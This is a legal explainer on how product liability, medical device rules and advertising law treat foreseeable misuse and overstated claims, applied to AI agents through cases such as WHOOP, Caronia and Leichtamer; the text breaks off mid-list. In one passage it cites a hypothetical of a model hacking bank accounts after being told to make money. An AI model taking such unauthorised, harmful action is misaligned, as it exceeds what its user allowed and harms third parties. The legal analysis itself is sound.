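# Foreseeable misuse and overstated capabilities: what the law asks of product makers, and what it would ask of AI agent developers

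## The three bodies of law and the two grounds for a duty

A company that sells a product can owe legal duties that extend beyond the use described in its manual. In the United States and the European Union, these duties come mainly from three bodies of law. Product liability law provides compensation for people injured by a defective product. Medical device regulation controls which devices a company may sell and what it may claim for them. Advertising law forbids claims that mislead buyers, even if no one is injured. In all three, it matters which misuse the maker could have foreseen and what its promotion led people to believe the product could do. Both questions now arise for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf with software, websites or accounts, but only some of this law already binds their developers.

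In an invented case, a developer (the company that trains and markets an agent) advertises its agent with the line "It handles your paperwork." A customer gives the agent access to her email and her health insurer's website and tells it to claim for a knee operation. The agent submits the form with the wrong procedure code, and the insurer refuses to pay. By the time she notices, the deadline for an appeal has passed and she owes the hospital $9,000. The developer had told her in the small print to check everything the agent produces, but she never opened the form.

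### What each body of law can do

Product liability in the United States is state law and varies from state to state. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, lists negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty as the main claims. Under negligence, a maker pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. The classic text of the strict rule is section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a 1965 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. CALI's casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reprints the rule, which applies even if the seller "has exercised all possible care" and even if the injured user never bought anything from that seller.

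The Institute's later Restatement (Third), of 1998, sorts defects into three kinds:

- A *manufacturing defect* is a unit that came out wrong, so that it departs from its own intended design.
- A *design defect* is a danger in the whole product line. A reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and without it the product is not reasonably safe.
- *Failure to warn* has the same structure, with reasonable instructions or warnings in place of the alternative design.

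Manufacturing defects probably matter least for agents. In a 2007 case that CALI includes, a truck owner had won damages from Ford, but the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had not asked the jury whether the truck departed from Ford's specifications. An agent that fills in a form wrongly has usually not departed from its developer's specifications. Every customer on the same version gets the same model, so the complaint has to be about the design, the warnings or the advertising.

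"Strict" liability for design and warnings is less strict than its name suggests, because both definitions depend on what a reasonable maker would have done. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes product liability as a mix of standards, some strict and some closer to negligence. States also disagree about how to test a design. An older test compares the product's danger with what ordinary consumers expect. According to *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024), about half the states have dropped or restricted that test and instead weigh a design's risks against its utility. The choice of test matters for a maker that overstates what its product can do, because advertising helps shape consumers' expectations.

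The European Union applies a version of the expectations test everywhere. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats AI systems as products and makes a maker liable, even without fault, if its product lacks the safety that the public at large may expect. Canada relies on negligence alone, as Torys' *Who is responsible when AI causes harm?* explains.

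None of this helps the customer much, because her loss is only financial. The Restatement (Third) covers harm to persons or property. According to the European Parliament's summary, the EU directive covers death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological damage), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A financial loss alone, such as her $9,000 hospital bill, does not trigger liability under the directive. If the refused claim had led the hospital to cancel a second operation, and her knee had got worse, she would have an injury to sue over, but she would still have to prove the chain of causes.

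An express warranty suits a financial loss better. Under New York's statute, *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample* (New York State Senate, 2014), a seller creates one by stating a fact or making a promise about the goods that becomes part of the basis of the bargain. The seller need not use the word "warrant" or intend to give a warranty, but mere opinion or praise does not count. The claim "It handles your paperwork" is a hard case because it describes a function but names no type of form and no error rate. The statute covers only goods, and lawyers can argue over whether a software subscription qualifies.

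Medical device regulation applies before anyone is harmed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by risk, according to its *Overview of Device Regulation*. For most devices in the middle class, the manufacturer must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Most devices in the highest class need full approval, for which the manufacturer submits clinical data to support its claims. After the sale, the manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries to which the device may have contributed. False or misleading labeling can make a device "misbranded", and Hughes Hubbard's *Medical Device Approval and Regulation in the United States* notes that nobody may market a misbranded device there.

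Whether a product falls under these rules depends largely on its intended use. The federal rule, in the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, allows the agency to infer intent from advertising and from oral or written statements, not only from the label. The paperwork agent is very unlikely to count as a device, because filling in an insurance form is office work. But it could become one if its developer advertised it as able to set insulin doses.

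A seller can break advertising law without injuring anyone. Under the policy statement on deception from the US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (1983), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what consumers choose or do. The agency does not have to find anyone whom the advertisement deceived. It generally does not act against puffery, which is exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, but this exemption is narrower than sellers tend to hope. One company defended calling its television antenna an "electronic miracle" as puffery and lost, because its other exaggerated claims gave buyers a reason to believe the phrase.

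In its guidance for advertisers, the FTC also says that a company must have proof of a claim before it runs the advertisement, and that small print cannot contradict the headline. Its example is a diet product that promises a ten-pound loss in a week "without dieting" and adds "Diet and exercise required" at the bottom. The instruction to check everything contradicts the main claim in the same way if a reasonable reader takes "handles your paperwork" to mean that she can leave the paperwork alone. The agency can order a company to stop, with fines of $53,088 per day per advertisement for later violations, and companies have had to refund buyers or run corrective advertisements. A refund would return the customer's subscription fee but would not pay the hospital.

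### Foreseeable misuse and overstated capability

A maker's responsibility for uses outside its instructions rests on two grounds. The first is misuse that it could have foreseen, which *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The second is overclaiming, which means stating or implying that the product could do more, or do it more reliably, than the maker's evidence showed.

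Misuse and overstated capabilities can each occur without the other. People fall asleep while operating machines whose capabilities nobody overstated, and a buyer can follow every instruction and still get less than the advertisement promised.

In practice the two grounds often occur together, because a claim changes what users attempt. A customer who reads "It handles your paperwork" and leaves the form unopened is doing roughly what the developer's line invited, so the developer can hardly call her behaviour a surprise. If the developer had written "It drafts your forms. You check and send them," some customers would still send drafts unread, but the developer could say with some justification that they had ignored the point of the product.

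European law builds this link into its definitions. The AI Act's definition of "intended purpose" includes uses specified in "promotional or sales materials and statements" as well as in the instructions. A slogan can therefore make a use part of the intended purpose even if the small print treats it as misuse. Under the European Parliament and Council's directive, a product's presentation also affects how much safety the public may expect, and warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. So a single advertising claim can both raise the level of safety a developer must provide and add to the uses it must plan for.

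The argument depends on the claim having changed the customer's behaviour. If the customer never saw the advertisement and would have trusted any agent with the form, a private lawsuit based on the slogan would be weaker. That would matter much less in an FTC case, because the FTC needs to show only that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers.

### Why general-purpose agents strain the rules

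Most of these rules developed around products with one main job, which a general-purpose agent doesn't have. OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). On 2 December, OpenAI lowered the plan required to use it from $100 to $20 a month and released it in Europe. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists travel arrangements, budgeting and debugging computer systems among its tasks. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a helper that "always has your back" and told the audience they could delegate ambitious work to it as they would to an engineer or a chief of staff.

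Meta sells a rival called Muse. CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* reports that Anthropic has previewed Claude Duet, a "proactive agent" currently available only by waitlist. Google's Gemini has a mode that phones businesses, analyzes utility bills and completes purchases under spending caps, according to Newsroom America.

The first difficulty is defining an agent's intended use. If an agent is meant to do anything one might ask of a chief of staff, almost nothing counts as misuse. The terms of service can limit its purpose to a short list, but the advertising may contradict them. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) criticises the Act's definition of foreseeable misuse for not specifying whose intention determines the purpose. That criticism seems overstated for an agent sold directly to consumers, because the Act defines "intended purpose"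 by reference to the provider, which in that case is the developer. It is stronger when other businesses adapt the agent or use it for their own purposes. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives the example of an employer that screens CVs with a general-purpose assistant although its maker forbids this. The employer would have changed the intended purpose, and could take on a provider's duties without realising it.

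Testing is also harder for agents, because no developer can test every task that a customer might delegate. The maker of a single-purpose product can test that purpose and call it a validated use, meaning one for which it has evidence that the product works and is acceptably safe. Forlini says OpenAI's LifeVal evaluation covers tasks like booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. Good results on those tasks would provide little evidence about a medical claim, though OpenAI may well have other evidence.

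Agents also remove a safeguard that older software had by accident. A person has to read a chatbot's wrong answer before it can do any harm, but an agent can act on its own error, for example by submitting a form. Telling users to check everything fits poorly with a product they use so that they don't have to.

### Careless over-reliance and deliberate harm

The word "misuse" covers two different kinds of conduct. The first is over-reliance. The customer with the knee operation had a lawful goal, and the developer had encouraged her to pursue it with the agent, but she trusted the agent more than its reliability justified. The second is using an agent to cause damage intentionally, such as by having it write a computer worm.

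The EU directive distinguishes fairly well between over-reliance, which fits its description of reasonably foreseeable use, and crime, which apparently does not. Reasonably foreseeable use includes use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and the directive's examples of misuse that a maker must expect are a machine operator's lapse of concentration and the behaviour of children.

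American law is less settled. Van der Merwe and colleagues report a modern trend under which a third party's misuse breaks the causal chain between the maker and the injury only if the maker could not have foreseen it. AI companies warn publicly about criminal misuse, so they would struggle to call it unforeseeable. Yet some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability socially undesirable. States may well split similarly over AI.

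The distinction matters because claims about a product lead to misuse mainly by encouraging over-reliance. A slogan about paperwork does not lead people to commit crimes. Over-reliance and deliberate misuse also call for different precautions. A screen asking the user to confirm each submission may catch a careless user's mistake, but it will not stop a determined attacker.

Some harm falls under neither ground. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a model that hacks into bank accounts after a user tells it to make money. The user has not misused the model, so the dispute would be about the product itself. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

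### Existing law, analogy and proposal

Only some of these duties bind an agent developer today, and this report uses three labels to distinguish them. *Existing law* means an enacted or court-made rule that covers agents. The FTC's rules on deception are the clearest example, since they apply to advertising for most products and services.

Some enacted rules have a delayed start. The EU liability directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected that date by one day. Dots reached the European market less than a week before that date, but the directive may soon cover it anyway, because a substantial modification through a software update counts as a new release. The AI Act's duties for the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, which include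 screening job applicants, start on 2 December 2027 for most systems, after a postponement described in DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

*Analogy* means that a rule binds another kind of maker, such as a device manufacturer or a carmaker, and would apply to an agent developer only if a court or regulator extended its reasoning. For example, the FDA's rule that a product's intended use can be inferred from its advertising is existing law for a glucose monitor but an analogy for a paperwork agent. American product liability is harder to label because courts have not settled whether software is a product.

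A *proposal* is a bill, a draft rule or a scholar's recommendation that binds nobody yet. One example is a licensing regime, which van der Merwe and colleagues discuss as an option for legislators. Under such a regime, a company would need a regulator's permission before developing or deploying especially dangerous AI systems, much as the maker of a high-risk medical device needs FDA approval before selling it.

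## Fixing the intended use: how medical device law reads a maker's claims

A developer has to decide what its agent is for before it can test that use or call another use misuse. Medical device law offers a detailed method for doing this, because in the United States the maker's intention decides whether a product is a medical device. The statute, reproduced in FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), defines a device as an article intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The same substance can therefore fall inside or outside the FDA's authority, and liquid silicone for industrial use falls outside it. When a clinic operator injected silicone to enlarge patients' buttocks, the government prosecuted. Its evidence of intended use included what the operator had told patients about the results.

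### How the FDA infers intent

The FDA amended its rule on intended uses and answered its critics in the Federal Register (2021). Under the rule, "intended uses" refers to the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labeling, or of that person's representatives. "Objective" means that the agency infers the intent from evidence and need not accept the company's own account. In a prosecution over synthetic marijuana labeled as incense, the judge told the jury to decide what a reasonable person would conclude the seller intended, given all the relevant information.

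An investigator would probably start with the company's labels, its advertisements and its sales staff's remarks, then look at the product's design and how the company sells it. The examples below come from drug and device law, and the equivalents for an agent are analogies.

| Kind of evidence | Example from drug or device law | Possible equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Honey became a drug when its seller called it a panacea for various diseases | A pricing page that promises to explain what is wrong with you |
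| Product name | "CardioCalm" implies an effect on the heart | A name that includes "doctor" or "nurse" |
| Design | A stent has the right size for a different use from the one its maker claims | A built-in form for symptoms and current medicines |
| Circumstances of sale | A seller offers balloons of laughing gas in the parking lot of a rock concert | A sales campaign aimed at patients leaving hospital |
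| Actual use | The only customer for a brand of latex gloves bought them solely for medical work | Usage logs full of requests for a diagnosis |

Sometimes one piece of evidence settles the question, and sometimes the FDA needs several.

A disclaimer also counts as evidence, but it doesn't decide the outcome. Sellers have marked synthetic drugs "not for human consumption" and growth hormone "for research only", and juries convicted them anyway. The FDA argues that if only promotional claims counted, a company could escape regulation by leaving them out or making false ones. It accepts that claims may matter more when the product has no medical effect. Honey, for example, is a drug only if somebody sells it as one, but a product with a real effect on the body can be a drug even if its seller makes no claims.

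### Why knowledge of off-label use is not enough

Doctors may generally use an authorised drug or device for a purpose the FDA has not cleared or approved, and manufacturers often learn of this off-label use. The older version of the rule required a maker that knew of such a use to supply adequate labeling for it. In 2017 the FDA issued a replacement based on the "totality of the evidence", but industry groups petitioned against it and it never took effect. Under the current text, reproduced in eCFR, the FDA will not treat the maker of an authorised device as intending an unapproved use "based solely on" the maker's knowledge that health care providers use the device that way.

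This seems fair. The doctor has made a medical judgment about an individual patient, and the maker neither asked for that judgment nor controls it. If knowing about a use were enough, a company would have to seek approval for every use its customers invented.

But the word "solely" limits the protection. Commenters asked the FDA to remove it, or to count a company's knowledge of an off-label use only if the company's promotion had made that use widespread. The agency refused, so knowledge can still count alongside other evidence. The law firm Sidley objected in *Four Ways FDA's New Intended Use Regulations Affect Drug and Medical Device* (2021) that the rule replaces a standard based mainly on claims with a broader and "potentially standardless" one. The FDA did give examples of what it would not consider relevant to intended use, such as safety warnings that a company sends doctors to reduce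 the risk of an unapproved use. Without that exclusion, a company that learned of a danger would have a reason to keep quiet about it.

A footnote in the Federal Register limits this protection to products already lawfully on sale as medical products for at least one use. A general chatbot is not one of them, so its developer could not rely on the protection. Knowing that people use the chatbot for medical purposes would not necessarily be enough to make it a device, but the FDA has not ruled that out.

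### When a new claim changes a product's legal status

The FDA authorises a device for particular uses. If the maker starts to promote a substantially different use, it may need a new authorisation, and until it has one it is selling an unapproved or misbranded device, even if the product is unchanged and no one has been injured. The legal terms are broader than they sound. An "adulterated" device may be free of contamination but lack the premarket approval it needed, and a device can be "misbranded" because its labeling is false or because its maker failed to notify the agency before marketing it. Device makers must also manage risks and report injuries.

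The FDA ties authorisation closely to use, as its treatment of dormant software functions shows. If a company builds a function into a device but locks it, the agency may leave that function out of its review. The company must then obtain any authorisation the function needs before unlocking it. By contrast, users of a general-purpose agent can ask for anything the model can do unless the developer has blocked it.

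Intended use can also change after a device leaves its manufacturer. Under the same rule, a distributor or seller that intends a different use than the manufacturer did must supply adequate labeling for that use. If a deployer (a business that builds someone else's model into its own product) turned a general model into a symptom checker, the FDA would presumably look first at the deployer's claims. The developer's claims would matter if it had promoted the model to deployers for that purpose.

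### The European definitions

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 defines a device's "intended purpose" in Article 2(12) by the manufacturer's label, instructions, promotional or sales materials and statements, and clinical evaluation. Because these all come from the manufacturer, the definition leaves less room than the American rule to infer a product's purpose from how customers use it. In *Brain Products*, a 2012 case about a system for recording brain activity, the EU's Court of Justice held that a product does not need certification as a medical device if its manufacturer did not conceive it for medical purposes. The regulation's preamble likewise excludes general-purpose software, even when a hospital uses it.

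Article 7 of the regulation restricts what a manufacturer may claim for a device, and it covers names, trademarks and pictures as well as text. A manufacturer may not claim functions the device lacks, create a false impression about diagnosis or treatment, or leave out a likely risk. It also may not suggest uses outside the intended purpose covered by the conformity assessment, the EU's check before sale. A claim about some other use can therefore breach Article 7 even if it later turns out to be true.

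The AI Act follows the same model. Its definition of intended purpose, in Article 3(12), covers promotional material, as the device regulation's does, and adds the technical documentation and the "specific context and conditions of use". Several of the Act's high-risk categories depend on purpose. If a developer's promotional video shows its agent ranking job applicants, regulators have good evidence that the agent's intended purpose includes recruitment, one of the high-risk uses.

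### Off-label promotion and free speech

In the United States, the First Amendment complicates any rule that uses a company's statements against it. In the leading case, *United States v. Caronia*, the government recorded Alfred Caronia, a sales representative for the narcolepsy drug Xyrem, discussing unapproved ("off-label") uses of the drug with a doctor. A jury convicted him of conspiring to introduce a misbranded drug into commerce, but in 2012 the federal appeals court in New York overturned the conviction by two votes to one. It held that the government could not prosecute manufacturers or their representatives merely for speech that promotes the lawful off-label use of an approved drug. Doctors were free to prescribe Xyrem off-label, and the majority saw little sense in stopping its maker from telling them about those uses.

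The government replies that the offence is selling a product for an unauthorised use, and that the speech is only evidence of what the seller intended. The Supreme Court allowed this kind of reasoning in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), and the FDA notes in the Federal Register that several courts have since applied it to drugs and devices. In 2016 the *Caronia* court confirmed that it had left the theory open. The FDA also argues that if true statements could never count against a company, it could sell a dangerous product by describing one real effect. The silicone, for example, did enlarge tissue, but it could also cause embolisms and death.

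Whether this reply works seems to depend on the other evidence. If the design or the sales channel also points to the unapproved use, the statement is one piece of evidence among several. But when nearly the whole case consists of what a salesman said to a doctor, it is hard to see the difference between using his words as evidence and punishing him for them. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market law group, goes further in *In re FDA Amendments to Intended Uses Regulations*, complaining that the FDA could now treat almost any statement a manufacturer makes about its product as implicit promotion.

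The FDA set out a working compromise in its January 2025 guidance on sharing scientific information about unapproved uses. A company may share such information with health care providers if it is truthful, factual and unbiased, and if the company discloses that the FDA has not approved the use and gives providers what they need to judge the evidence. The underlying studies should be scientifically sound, and the company should avoid persuasive marketing techniques such as celebrity endorsements. If a company follows these recommendations, the FDA does not intend to treat the communication on its own as evidence of a new intended use.

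Neither the guidance nor *Caronia* would help the developer of a consumer chatbot much, because both concern products that the FDA has already authorised for some use, and an audience of professionals who can assess a study. In a 2008 case about a sterilizer that lacked authorisation, another appeals court declined to resolve the free-speech question because there was "no lawful activity for speech to promote". A chatbot does have lawful uses, such as writing emails, but those would not make it lawful as an unauthorised diagnostic device.

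### WHOOP's blood pressure feature

In 2025, the fitness band maker WHOOP was selling a feature called Blood Pressure Insights, which gives the wearer a daily estimate of systolic and diastolic pressure. The feature uses overnight sensor data that the wearer calibrates with a reading from an ordinary cuff, according to the FDA Group's *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown*. WHOOP said in a blog post that the feature was "not a medical device" and could not diagnose or manage medical conditions. It met with the FDA twice in May 2025 and argued that the feature fell under a statutory exclusion for software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease.

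The agency disagreed. FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025), dated 14 July, relied mainly on what the feature did. The agency reasoned that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. It had treated other blood pressure monitors as devices even though their labels never mentioned diagnosis. It saw further evidence of a diagnostic purpose in WHOOP's display, which marked a target range in green, yellow and orange, and in the company's statements, including a promise of "medical-grade" insights and a suggestion that higher blood pressure might go with poor sleep. The FDA concluded that the disclaimers could not outweigh the design, and it cited evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. It worried that a falsely low estimate would reassure someone with high blood pressure, who might then go without treatment.

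Device lawyers criticized the letter. *Blood Pressure Rising* (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025) called the approach aggressive and pointed out that less than a month earlier the US health secretary had told Congress he wanted all Americans to use wearables, naming WHOOP's among them. Mondaq's *FDA Warning Letter Reminds Industry That Wellness Claims Only Go So Far* suggested that WHOOP might invoke the First Amendment and argue that the FDA should not regulate a wellness product whose marketing claims are true. In August WHOOP said it would not disable the feature, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025).

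On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its General Wellness guidance, which now allows a non-invasive wearable to show blood pressure if the maker intends the figure solely for wellness. If the values look like clinical ones, the maker must have validated them, for example through its own testing. The product may not prompt any specific clinical action. A claim of "medical or clinical grade" takes the product outside the policy, and the FDA expects all marketing to stay within the stated intended use. The law firm Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) describes the change as a departure from the position in the WHOOP letter.

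The FDA closed the case in June 2026. Its *Closeout Letter* (2026) gives two reasons: WHOOP had changed the feature and its labeling, and the FDA had updated its wellness policy. The letter does not describe WHOOP's changes, so outsiders cannot tell from it which reason was decisive. The FDA said only that it did not intend to enforce the device requirements against the modified version, and it did not concede that the original feature was not a device. Guidance does not bind the FDA, so later leadership could return to the 2025 position without amending the rule on intended uses.

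The episode is useful to AI developers because it shows how much a product's regulatory status now depends on how the company presents a measurement. A wristband that shows a validated blood pressure reading next to the wearer's hours of sleep can count as a wellness product, but it falls outside the policy if the company advertises the reading for monitoring hypertension.

### Chatbots and agents that give medical advice

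A chatbot usually produces advice and not measurements, so a different guidance document is closer to the point. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency reissued on 29 January, explains when software that helps with medical decisions is not a device. Congress set four conditions, and the software has to meet all of them:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory instruments.
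- It works with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
- It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that he or she need not rely primarily on the software.

The January 2026 guidance is more lenient towards software for doctors than software for patients. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules when software recommends a single option to a doctor because only that option is clinically appropriate. But the agency says that software giving such recommendations to patients or caregivers, such as a program that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose, meets the definition of a device. Meeting the definition does not always mean that a company needs permission to sell, because under other policies the FDA does not enforce the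 rules for some low-risk health software.

Read literally, that position would cover any consumer chatbot that tells someone how to treat a rash. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested whether they could induce GPT-4 and Llama 3 to give the kind of decision support that would make a product a medical device. Both models did so readily across a range of scenarios, although the FDA had authorised neither for that purpose. Developers have released many newer models since, so the study is a dated measure of how today's chatbots behave.

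Even a perfect replication on current models would not settle the legal question, however, because the four conditions, like the definition of a device, concern what the software is *intended* to do. The study shows what the models can produce when a researcher asks. The FDA may consider that as evidence about design, but it is weaker than the evidence against WHOOP, which built a feature solely to estimate blood pressure, whereas a language model can discuss a rash because it can discuss almost anything.

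The evidence of actual use is also mixed. Developers know that people ask chatbots about their health, and under the footnote in the Federal Register, they do not get the protection that device makers have. But in the latex glove case, the only customer bought the product solely for medical work. A chatbot whose users mostly want help with essays and spreadsheets is quite different. On balance, the FDA would have a difficult case against a general chatbot whose developer makes no health claims.

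Dedicated health products are much closer than general chatbots to counting as medical devices. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate part of its chatbot where users can connect medical records and wellness apps, and said it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Within days, Anthropic added connections that let some Claude subscribers share lab results and health records. A tool for importing medical records obviously has a health purpose, so it provides design evidence of intended use that the chatbot alone does not. OpenAI's statement helps its case, but the FDA could treat it as it treated WHOOP's disclaimers and ask whether the product's design and actual use support it.

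The answer would probably depend on what such a product does with the records. Explaining in plain language what a cholesterol test measures is close to what a reference book does, while telling the user to halve a dose is a treatment recommendation to a patient. Many responses fall between the two, such as advice that a result is worth raising with a doctor. Under its wellness policy, the FDA tolerates such a notice from a wearable if it names no disease and does not call the result abnormal. It would be reasonable to extend the same tolerance to a chatbot, but this is an analogy from the policy on wearables.

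Agents raise a further difficulty because they act. In the FDA's view, software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth condition, since the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. An agent that changes the settings on a user's insulin pump leaves nobody time for that review. By contrast, an agent that reorders a prescription on the date the pharmacy gave is doing clerical work, even though it is ordering a drug.

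### Can a product sold for everything have an intended use?

A developer might object that this method assumes a product has a particular purpose. A company that sells an agent for any task has no particular use in mind, medical or otherwise. No one treats a laptop as a medical device because its owner looks up symptoms on it. European law supports this objection to a considerable extent, because it has an exclusion for general-purpose software.

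The usual reply is that a broad claim widens the maker's responsibility. On this view, a company that invites customers to delegate anything has invited them to delegate medical decisions too, and it should not profit from the broad claim while denying responsibility for part of what it covers. American device law gives this reply some technical support. The rule refers to intended *uses*, in the plural, and the FDA can assess one function of a product as a device without assessing the others as devices. A product's harmless functions therefore do not excuse one that calculates insulin doses.

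The reply goes too far, though, as a claim about device law. The honey seller's claim was very broad, but it was about diseases. "Ask it anything" mentions no disease, patient or treatment, so a regulator who relied on it alone would have to supply the medical purpose herself. The reply is stronger under the AI Act, because a provider that offers its system for every task and excludes none has arguably included the high-risk ones.

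Developers who say an agent can do "anything" usually also publish suggested prompts, demonstration videos and customer stories. Regulators in the US and Europe can use these company statements as evidence of intended use, but the examples can also help the developer. Altman's comparison of OpenAI's Dots agent to a chief of staff suggests office work, which doesn't normally include adjusting medication, so it could help OpenAI argue that the agent isn't intended for that use.

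A change in advertising, with no change to the code, could lead the FDA to treat the invented paperwork agent from the knee-operation case as a medical device. If the developer advertises "It handles your paperwork", the FDA has no reason to take an interest. "It looks after your health" states a vague purpose, so the agency would need to examine the agent's features and the rest of the advertising. "It reads your lab results and tells you which medicines to stop" is a claim about treatment addressed to patients, and the FDA could then call the agent an unapproved device.

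## Working out which misuse is foreseeable

A developer that has decided what its agent is for must still plan for some unintended uses. Product liability law limits this duty to misuse that a reasonable maker would expect. Whether a misuse counts as foreseeable depends largely on how generally a court describes it. A developer can foresee that somebody will use its agent for fraud, but not that a particular customer will defraud a particular relative in a given month.

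### The American tests

According to the commentary to the 1965 Restatement, a seller is not liable when a customer misuses a bottle by knocking it against a radiator to get the cap off and is injured. The commentary referred to "normal" use, which courts have since widened to any intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the 1998 Restatement, a maker has to consider foreseeable misuse when it designs the product and writes the warnings. But some conduct is so unreasonable, unusual and costly to prevent that the maker has no duty to guard against it.

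Makers aren't liable for a misuse just because they can foresee it. Knife makers can foresee stabbings, but no reasonable alternative design would prevent them and still cut meat.

States differ on when a maker can raise misuse as a defence. Under a Michigan statute, the maker is not liable for misuse unless it was reasonably foreseeable, and the judge decides whether it was. Indiana gives sellers a defence if they could not reasonably have expected the misuse when they sold the product. California's standard jury instruction is harder on makers, who must prove that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary" that they could not reasonably foresee it and that it should count as the sole cause of the harm. Even where the defence fails, the user's carelessness may reduce the damages.

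Indiana's focus on the time of sale suits a car better than an agent. A carmaker loses control of a car when it leaves the factory. An agent usually runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can study how people use it and change it quickly. A court could reasonably judge the developer by what the developer knew when the harm occurred, though that would extend the rule beyond its wording.

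If a third party commits a crime with the product, the maker will usually argue that the crime broke the chain of causation. Under section 449 of the 1965 Restatement, that argument fails if the likelihood of such a crime was one of the hazards that made the maker's conduct negligent. A company that sells a defective lock, for example, cannot avoid liability by blaming the burglar. By the same reasoning, a developer that carelessly let strangers take over customers' agents could not avoid liability by blaming the thief who did so. The rule is less predictable for products that work as designed, as the decisions protecting gun makers show.

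### How advertising makes misuse foreseeable

In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), a Mercury Cougar, built by Ford, crashed at more than 100 miles an hour after the tread separated from one of its Goodyear tires, which had been proven safe only up to 85. Ford argued that driving so fast was an abnormal use, but a federal appeals court, applying Louisiana law, disagreed. The court reasoned that Ford had fitted an engine that could take the car past 100 and had aimed the car at young drivers, so it should have expected some of them to exceed 85. Ford therefore owed them an adequate warning about tread separation or some other protection. The court assumed, without analysing particular advertisements, that Ford's marketing had exploited the car's speed, so the decision depends at least as much on the engine as on the marketing.

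Advertising played a larger part in *Leichtamer v. American Motors* (1981). A Jeep pitched over forwards on a steep hill at an off-road club in Ohio, killing the driver and his wife and leaving one of the two passengers in the back paraplegic. The passengers claimed that the roll bar had given way and made their injuries worse, not that a defect had made the Jeep overturn. American Motors had run television commercials of Jeeps going up and down steep hills and had promoted the roll bar as added protection. The Ohio Supreme Court treated the advertising as relevant to what an ordinary buyer would expect. It also upheld punitive damages, because the company could foresee such accidents and had not tested whether the roll bar would protect people in them.

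Driving a Jeep down a hill is hardly misuse after commercials like those. An agent developer would be in a similar position if its demonstration video showed the agent appealing against an insurer's refusal. The developer could not plausibly call such appeals an unexpected use, and a court following *Leichtamer* would want to know whether the developer had tested them. An injured customer would need to have seen the video to claim that it misled her, but not to argue that her use was foreseeable, because the video is evidence of what the developer could expect from its customers in general.

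Promotion can also make a third party's recklessness foreseeable. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered money to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers raced to find him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld the station's liability and rejected its free-speech defence. The station had created a race on public roads and told teenagers about it, though it had not asked anyone to speed.

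*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) is the closest software parallel to the Cougar. Three young men died in a car that had exceeded 100 miles an hour while one of them was using a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. Their parents alleged that users believed the app would reward them for high speeds. A federal appeals court allowed the negligent-design claim to continue, holding that the law protecting websites from liability for their users' posts did not block it. The court did not decide whether the crash was foreseeable.

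### How device makers look for misuse in advance

Courts judge foreseeability after the accident, when almost any misuse looks obvious. Makers of medical devices have to look for foreseeable misuse before release, and they usually use two international standards to do it, ISO 14971 for risk management and IEC 62366-1 for usability, including the mistakes people make with a device's controls and displays. Neither standard binds the developer of an office agent, but most of the method would transfer.

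ISO 14971 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The behaviour may be deliberate or accidental, and the user may be a professional or a layperson. IEC 62366-1 adds *use error*, an action or omission that leads to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. The term doesn't imply that the user is at fault, since a confusing screen may be the cause. *Abnormal use* is a deliberate violation that no further reasonable change to the interface could control. Before a maker classifies rule-breaking as abnormal use, it therefore has to consider whether a reasonable change to the interface could have prevented it.

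Put together and simplified, the two standards give this procedure:

1. Describe the intended users, their tasks and the setting in which they will work.
2. Identify the parts of the interface that affect safety, and the ways in which users could misread them, misunderstand them or press the wrong thing.
3. Collect predictable departures from the instructions. Complaints, incidents with similar products and observation of real users are good places to look.
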